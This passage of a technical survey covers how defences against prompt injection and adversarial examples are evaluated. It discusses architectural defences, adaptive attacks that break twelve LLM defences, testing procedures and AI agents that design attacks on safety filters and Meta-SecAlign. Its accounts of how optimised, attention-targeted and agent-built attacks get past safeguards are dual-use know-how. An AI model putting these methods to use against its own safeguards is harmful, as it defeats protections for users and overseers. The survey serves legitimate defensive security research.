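In another test, Zverev and colleagues gave the planted text instruction embeddings instead of rotated ones and changed nothing else. The model then followed the planted text almost twice as often. The rotation therefore prevented only about half of the failures in this test, and the rest occurred even though every planted token was correctly marked as data.

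ASIDE was tested only against fixed attacks. Its low attack success rates are weak evidence of how it would do against an optimised attack, because the rate for segment embeddings rose from at most 0.5% under fixed attacks to as much as 48.1% under GCG, an optimised attack.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how misleading fixed attacks can be for language models. The researchers attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose among four kinds of attack: gradients, reinforcement learning (in which a language model learns from its failed attempts), evolutionary search, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives the highest success rate from their automated attacks on each defence.

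| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
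| | MELON | 95% |

None of the twelve defenses changes the architecture. StruQ comes closest because it uses special delimiters for instructions and data, but it processes them with a standard transformer. The results therefore don't show that segment embeddings, ASIDE or AIR fail.

Labels might do better, because most of the successful attacks on the training-based defences imitated system instructions, and a label supplied by the application would still mark such text as data. But many of the texts that got past the filters were neither obviously harmful nor clearly meant to override the user. Labels offer less protection when planted text looks like information about the user's task, because the model is supposed to use that information.

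Nasr and colleagues also consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour. They generally recommend the other three kinds of attack. On a selected subset of tasks, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

### Attention biased by origin

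The most ambitious change so far appeared in September 2026. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give each token a "ring" number for its origin: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and trusted material, and 3 for untrusted material. Their provenance-aware transformer adds a vector for the ring to each token's embedding, much as segment embeddings do. It also changes the attention score between tokens i and j:

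$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

All layers share B, a table of 16 learned numbers, one for each pair of rings. At the start of the final training stage, B has a large negative value wherever the model's output or the user's text would attend to ring 3, and zero elsewhere.

Suppose that a token in the model's answer attends to one user token with a score of 1 and one untrusted token with a score of 4. The untrusted token gets 95% of the attention. With a penalty of 10, its score becomes −6 and its share falls to 0.09%. (The penalty here is invented, since the paper does not give the real one.)

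Zhang and colleagues compared this design with the same base model fine-tuned on injections but without the new components. For Llama-3-8B, they tested both versions on fixed attacks from three datasets that neither had trained on. The attacks succeeded 0.3% to 8.6% of the time against the model that was only fine-tuned, and 0.03% of the time or less against the model with the new architecture.

They then set B to zero in the trained model. Attack success rates on the same three datasets rose to between 68% and 90%, far above the 17% to 24% of the original model before any training. With the penalty in place during training, the rest of the network apparently learned little resistance to attacks. An attacker who could overcome the penalty would therefore face almost no other defense.

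### Fixed labels and the attacker's gradient

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't overcome the penalty by optimisation. The application assigns the ring number, so no choice of words can move a token out of ring 3, and the attacker has no gradient that would change the token's origin.

This is true of the label, but the attacker can change the words instead. The words also affect the output, through the embeddings and the attention scores, and those do have a gradient. PGD likewise succeeds by changing only the pixels of an image. In the example above, text that raised the untrusted token's score from 4 to 14 would cancel the penalty and give the token 95% of the attention again. Whether such text exists depends on the size of the real penalty and on how high the scores can go.

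The penalty weakens the gradient, which could be a mild form of gradient masking. The slope of an attention weight w with respect to its score is w(1 − w), and in the example it falls from 0.045 to 0.0009.

The argument would be correct if the penalty were infinite, because the words in ring 3 could not affect the answer, so there would be no gradient and no successful injection. But the model also could not use the untrusted document.

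The paper tests the defence with two white-box attacks on Llama-3-8B, GCG and NeuralExec, each optimised for 2,000 steps. Both use gradients, and NeuralExec optimises text on both sides of the planted instruction.

| Model | GCG | NeuralExec |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.71% | 48.44% |
| Fine-tuning only | 3.19% | 19.69% |
| Provenance-aware transformer | 1.44% | 1.56% |

These results are evidence that the architecture has some benefit. It adds 18 points to what fine-tuning achieves under NeuralExec, but less than two under GCG. The attacks drew on two of the datasets from the earlier tests, where fixed attacks had succeeded at most 0.03% of the time. Optimisation seems to have raised the success rate to about 1.5%, which suggests that the attacker had some useful signal.

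The test was weaker than its number of steps suggests. Both attacks searched for a single text that would work across many inputs, which is harder than finding one for each. Kariyappa and Suh optimised a separate text for each input, and with only 50 steps GCG succeeded 77% of the time on a similar model with delimiters and supervised training. Here it succeeded 3.19% of the time on the model with fine-tuning only. The training data and the attacker's goals differed, but a gap this large suggests that GCG missed many successful injections, and it may have missed them on the new architecture too.

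Neither attack was designed for the attention penalty. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) show in *May I have your Attention?* how much such tailoring can matter. Their attack uses the model's attention and succeeded up to 70% of the time against StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that rely on fine-tuning. An attack of this type would test the provenance-aware transformer more directly, as would the search, reinforcement learning and human attackers that Nasr and colleagues recommend. The 2026 paper tried none of these three.

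The labels in its training examples and the matching test set also singled out the planted text, which was in ring 3 while the document around it was in ring 2. A real application that retrieves a web page can't identify the sentence an attacker planted, so it would have to put the whole page in ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress the legitimate content as well. Their test of general usefulness, in which the protected Llama-3-8B roughly matched the original, used 805 open-ended requests and did not measure how well the model could use an untrusted document.

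One suggestion is to sort retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted rings, which makes the defence depend on the application sorting them correctly. The 2026 paper *When Context Gets Root* describes how that can fail, with attacks that cause the software around a model to place untrusted text at a higher instruction level.

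## How to test whether a gain is real

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defences included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To check whether these better-tested defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. They reduced the accuracy of every defence to well below the original claim, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. The attacks used only well-known techniques, so the defences' inventors could have run them too.

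### Lessons from thirteen defences

The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones that had failed. For example, one defence rejects a picture if random noise changes the network's answer, or if an attack needs too many steps to change it. Its inventors attacked it with a loss made of four terms, and a single perturbation was unlikely to satisfy all four. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the network classified with high confidence, then used a binary search between it and the original picture to find a point that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the defence rejected none of the altered pictures.

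Besides simplicity, the survey draws six lessons:

- Attack the full defence, including any pre-processing, if it is differentiable.
- Find the one or two components that the defence depends on and target those.
- Choose an objective that is easy to optimise.
- Make sure that a higher loss always means a more successful attack.
- Try several optimisation methods, including ones without gradients.
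- Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training.

Some of the least obvious attack failures came from the choice of loss. One defence trains a detector for each class and assigns the image to the class whose detector scores highest. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. It could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged, so even a perfect optimiser could fail. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, pushing its detector's score above all the others. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

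They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack had been evaluated on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. They also argued informally that for any attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it, so no fixed attack is enough for every defence.

### A procedure for a new architecture

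The following steps test an architecture for the main problems described in the earlier sections. As in AutoAttack, a picture counts as broken if any one attack succeeds on it.

1. Attack the whole model. Run PGD through every component, and keep adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. An attack on only part of the model may find changes that the rest of it would undo.

2. Remove the new part or replace it with something smooth, compute adversarial examples on the altered network, and try them on the real one. If they work, the new part was only hiding them. One defence in the 2020 survey computed log(exp(y)) at its output, which mathematically just returns y but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Taking out this step was enough to break the defence.

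3. Average over randomness. Use enough random draws that adding more no longer helps, and include pictures that the network got wrong on the first try, since it may get them right on the next. If the network is deterministic but full of jumps, as with k-winners-take-all, the attacker can add noise to the picture and average over that.

4. Try attacks without gradients. If one of them finds many adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradients are misleading. These attacks are slow, and stopping one early can make a weak network look robust.

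5. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, so on CIFAR-10 the network can't get more than 10% right. If the measured accuracy is higher than that, the attack is faulty.

6. Compare with the unmodified network. Keep the weights the same if possible, or else the training, and use the strongest available attack on each network. If the new design includes adversarial training, the baseline needs it too. Otherwise the new component gets the credit for what adversarial training achieves by itself.

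The choice of replacement in step 2 can change the measured robustness. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compares three replacements for thermometer encoding at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The network kept 18.5% accuracy when the attack used the identity function in the backward pass, 8.9% when it used a small learned linear layer, and 3.7% when it used two learned layers with a ReLU between them. The encoding is non-linear, so it makes sense that a non-linear replacement worked best. Testing only the identity function would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 14.8 points.

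The number of draws in step 3 also matters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, the corrected report on the multi-resolution network, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that their attack improved up to about 100 draws per step, but not consistently beyond that. They also plotted the loss over a small two-dimensional slice of possible pictures. The plot was full of spikes, but it became much smoother when they held the random numbers fixed. A plot like this takes little compute and can show which of the steps is likely to matter most.

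Randomness can also make a network misclassify pictures without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested a generative classifier that got some unaltered pictures wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until it was misclassified. The classifier's original evaluation had also failed the test in step 5. On handwritten digits, the original attacks did not bring accuracy to zero even when allowed to change each pixel by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn every digit grey.

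### Planting adversarial examples

Even after all these steps, the attacks may have been too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for this. The test alters the network so that every test picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then checks whether the attack finds it.

For a network whose last layer is linear, the test works as follows:

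1. Take a test picture and make many slightly altered copies. Some have changes well inside the budget, and others have changes of exactly the maximum size.
2. Run all the copies through the network up to its second-to-last layer and record the features.
3. Train a new last layer to give the copies inside the budget one label and the copies at its edge another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
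4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the unaltered picture.
5. Repeat for other pictures and record how often the attack succeeds.

Zimmermann and colleagues test whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defense. They replace the network's final layer with a two-class classifier trained to separate slightly perturbed copies of an input from copies at the edge of the perturbation budget. Every copy at the edge is then an adversarial example, so a sound attack should succeed nearly every time, and they set the pass mark at 95%. The rest of the network is unchanged, so anything there that masks the gradient still does.

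The researchers applied the test to thirteen published defences that stronger attacks had broken, including two that they broke themselves. The original evaluations of eleven failed the test. For one of these defences, a training method with a claimed accuracy of 60.15% under attack, the original attack scored 4% on the test. The researchers then found that a bug in the evaluation code had left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so the network behaved differently during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed with a perfect score and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

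The test would also have caught the problem with the multi-resolution network. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on the original evaluation code, the attack found only 60% of the planted examples.

A test like this can be too easy, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, passing means little. This happened with one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, where random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. The other used a working attack wrongly. It tried to move pictures away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the new classifier always labels the starting picture correctly.

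The test can also be too hard. Four of the improved attacks broke their defences but still fell short of the pass mark, although the researchers suspect that those attacks could be improved further. Passing is therefore a necessary check. A network with an unusual last layer needs its own version of the test. Failing means that the evaluation gives no good reason to think the defence is strong, though it doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

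*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) automates a different check, which screens networks for gradient masking before the computationally intensive attacks begin. Talluri reports that the screen was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. Missing a masked network is the more dangerous error here, but the 92% figure only measures false alarms.

### Admission rules and warning flags

RobustBench deals with weak attacks partly by excluding the networks most likely to defeat them. It generally accepts a network only if its gradients are not zero, its output is deterministic, and it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the clearest cases of shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients. They also exclude randomized smoothing, which is provably robust, so an excluded defence is not necessarily a bad one.

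AutoAttack's software also warns if the output changes when the same picture goes in twice, if the network returns probabilities instead of logits, if some gradients are exactly zero, or if the network seems to be running an optimisation. Another sign of trouble is if Square Attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a design that follows all of RobustBench's admission rules. The k-winners-take-all network, for example, is deterministic, has non-zero gradients and needs no optimization loop. RobustBench flags its AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable, and does the same for SODEF, the neural ODE layer that lost seven points to a transfer attack. BPDA also lowered the accuracy of the two MeanSparse networks on the CIFAR-10 list by a few points, but neither is flagged, probably because their gradients are still usable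 and only slightly misleading. The leaderboard lists the flag as unknown for about a third of the 99 entries.

The flags are therefore better at catching large errors than small ones. This limits their use for testing architectural changes, whose gains are often as small as the errors the flags are more likely to miss.

### Automating the search for an attack

Yao and colleagues partly disagreed with the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They noticed that hand-made attacks reuse the same parts, and built a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, that searches through combinations of them. It first looks for layers to remove, or to replace in the backward pass. It then chooses an attack method, its settings and a loss by testing many candidates on a few images and keeping the best for larger trials. Finally, it looks for more attacks that work on the images where the earlier ones failed.

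On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found adversarial examples for 3.0% to 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack. On the other 14 it did about as well, usually in less time. It also did better than one hand-made attack that was not one of its components. On a defence that detects and rejects adversarial examples, accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 31.6% under the inventors' own adaptive attack, and 26.87% after a long search with the tool.

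The time limit made a large difference on one adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, which kept 63.56% accuracy under the search's normal limit but only 17.70% when each attack had longer to run. On two defences from the 2020 survey, the tool did slightly worse than the best attack designed by people. Yao and colleagues say they automated only part of the process, since people still have to invent the attack components.

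Language models can, at least in principle, write new parts for attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this, with 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent gets a defence's code and has to alter images within the allowed budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones. Some of the defences are forms of adversarial training, so a perfect score may be impossible.

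In the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, which has the most recent scores, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, respectively. The exercises implement published defences in clean code, so much of the gap must come from the difficulty of working with messy research code.

The earlier version followed one agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, through each stage on the 51 real defences. The agent got 31 of them running in a usable form, found usable gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and made a full attack work on 11. No model succeeded on any of the 16 defences that used an outdated programming library, but these are failures of ordinary programming and are weak evidence about whether an agent can design an attack. When a defence's gradients pointed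 the wrong way, the agent never worked out how to fix them. This failure is more relevant to the 2020 claim, because choosing a stand-in for a new layer or averaging over its jumps is the same kind of work.

The benchmark's scores date from the middle of 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. *Claudini* (2026) has agents do something more ambitious: design general attack algorithms for language models. An agent starts with more than 30 published methods and their results, then repeatedly proposes a new method, writes the code, and tests it with a fixed amount of computation. The best new algorithm bypassed a safety filter on up to 80% of test requests, compared with less than half for the best existing one. Another new algorithm succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best tuned version of an existing method succeeded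 82% of the time.

Claudini argues that every defence should, at a minimum, be tested against attacks that an AI agent develops through automated research. Its results support that for language models, but they don't show an agent tailoring an attack to a new architecture. The agent used three unrelated models and random target text to develop the algorithm that beat Meta-SecAlign, so that attack was strong without any adaptation to its target. The agent did target the safety filter directly, but the filter is a standard transformer with no unusual layer to work around.

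The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning earlier methods, and they rarely produced new ideas. They did much worse without the library of published methods. This reliance on earlier work is less limiting than it sounds, because Tramèr and colleagues had broken all thirteen defences with known techniques. If recombining those techniques is usually enough, an agent that does it well could replace much of the manual work.

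The 2020 claim has therefore only partly held up. No fixed set of attacks is enough, as the recent MeanSparse results illustrate. But the stronger claim, that a person must design each attack by hand, looks increasingly doubtful. Agents already break more than a third of real defences without help, and nothing in the survey shows that the remaining steps need a human. Testing current agents on newly published architectures whose weaknesses nobody has described would settle the question. The benchmark can't quite do this, because published attacks exist for some of its defences and may be in the models' training data. Its developers doubt that this has helped the agents much so far, since giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

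### When a failed attack is evidence

How much a failed attack proves depends on how likely it was to succeed if the defence were weak. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a claimed gain is real, and q the probability that the attack would expose a false one. If the attack never breaks a gain that is real, then after it fails, the probability that the gain is real is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

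Suppose that only one claimed gain in ten is real. If a gain survives an attack that exposes half of the false ones, the probability that it is real rises from 10% to 18%, compared with 69% if the attack exposes 95% of them. These figures are invented, but the record of past defences suggests that the starting probability should be low. Running several attacks that all follow the same gradient helps less than running independent ones, because whatever stops one is likely to stop the others.

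An attack is more likely to have a high q if it works on similar defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically adapts prompt injections to ten defences for AI agents. Five of these had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The adapted attacks got through four of the five but failed against Progent, which restricts what the agent's tools may do. That failure is informative because the same method beat the other four.

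Yao and colleagues ran their search on five conventional networks with adversarial training from RobustBench, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than AutoAttack did. The same tool had found large errors elsewhere. But every attack it found for these five networks was a variation on AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, so the result is weaker evidence that they would withstand a completely different kind of attack.

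Tramèr and colleagues could not fully break the defence that uses a detector for each class, but they gave four reasons for thinking that their remaining figures were close to its true robustness. The defence was simple and showed no sign of masking its gradients. The perturbations that fooled it looked meaningful to people, as they do for other robust models. The attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Finally, doubling the PGD steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. The second reason is weaker now, because the multi-resolution network also had gradients that people could interpret. The other three still seem sound.

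### Mistakes on the attacker's side

Most mistakes in an attack make a network look more robust than it is. Against one defence from the 2020 survey, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with a different loss. These success rates normally differ by a few points at most, so Tramèr and colleagues read the defence's code and found that its version of PGD left out the sign function. Without it, the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient, which is often tiny when a network is confident.

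Less often, a mistake in the attack makes a defence look weaker than it is. The first attack on the multi-resolution network, for example, changed the pictures by more than the permitted amount. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures to disk and checking them with a separate program that only loads the original pictures and the original defence and runs the check. This can confirm both the size of every change and the label that the network gives. An attacker can also test the wrong network, such as a simplified copy. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success on their benchmark is not a definitive break, because they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings.

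Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the inventors of all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve replied, and all accepted that the attacks worked. Such agreement is easy to reach with images, because anyone can measure how much an image was changed and run the classifier on it.

Gains in robustness are harder to test in language models. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the judge can be wrong. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that works on the model may also cause the judge to err, so that a real success counts as a failure. In the extreme case, a defence that used the same judge to filter its own output would get a perfect score, even if the judge missed harmful answers.
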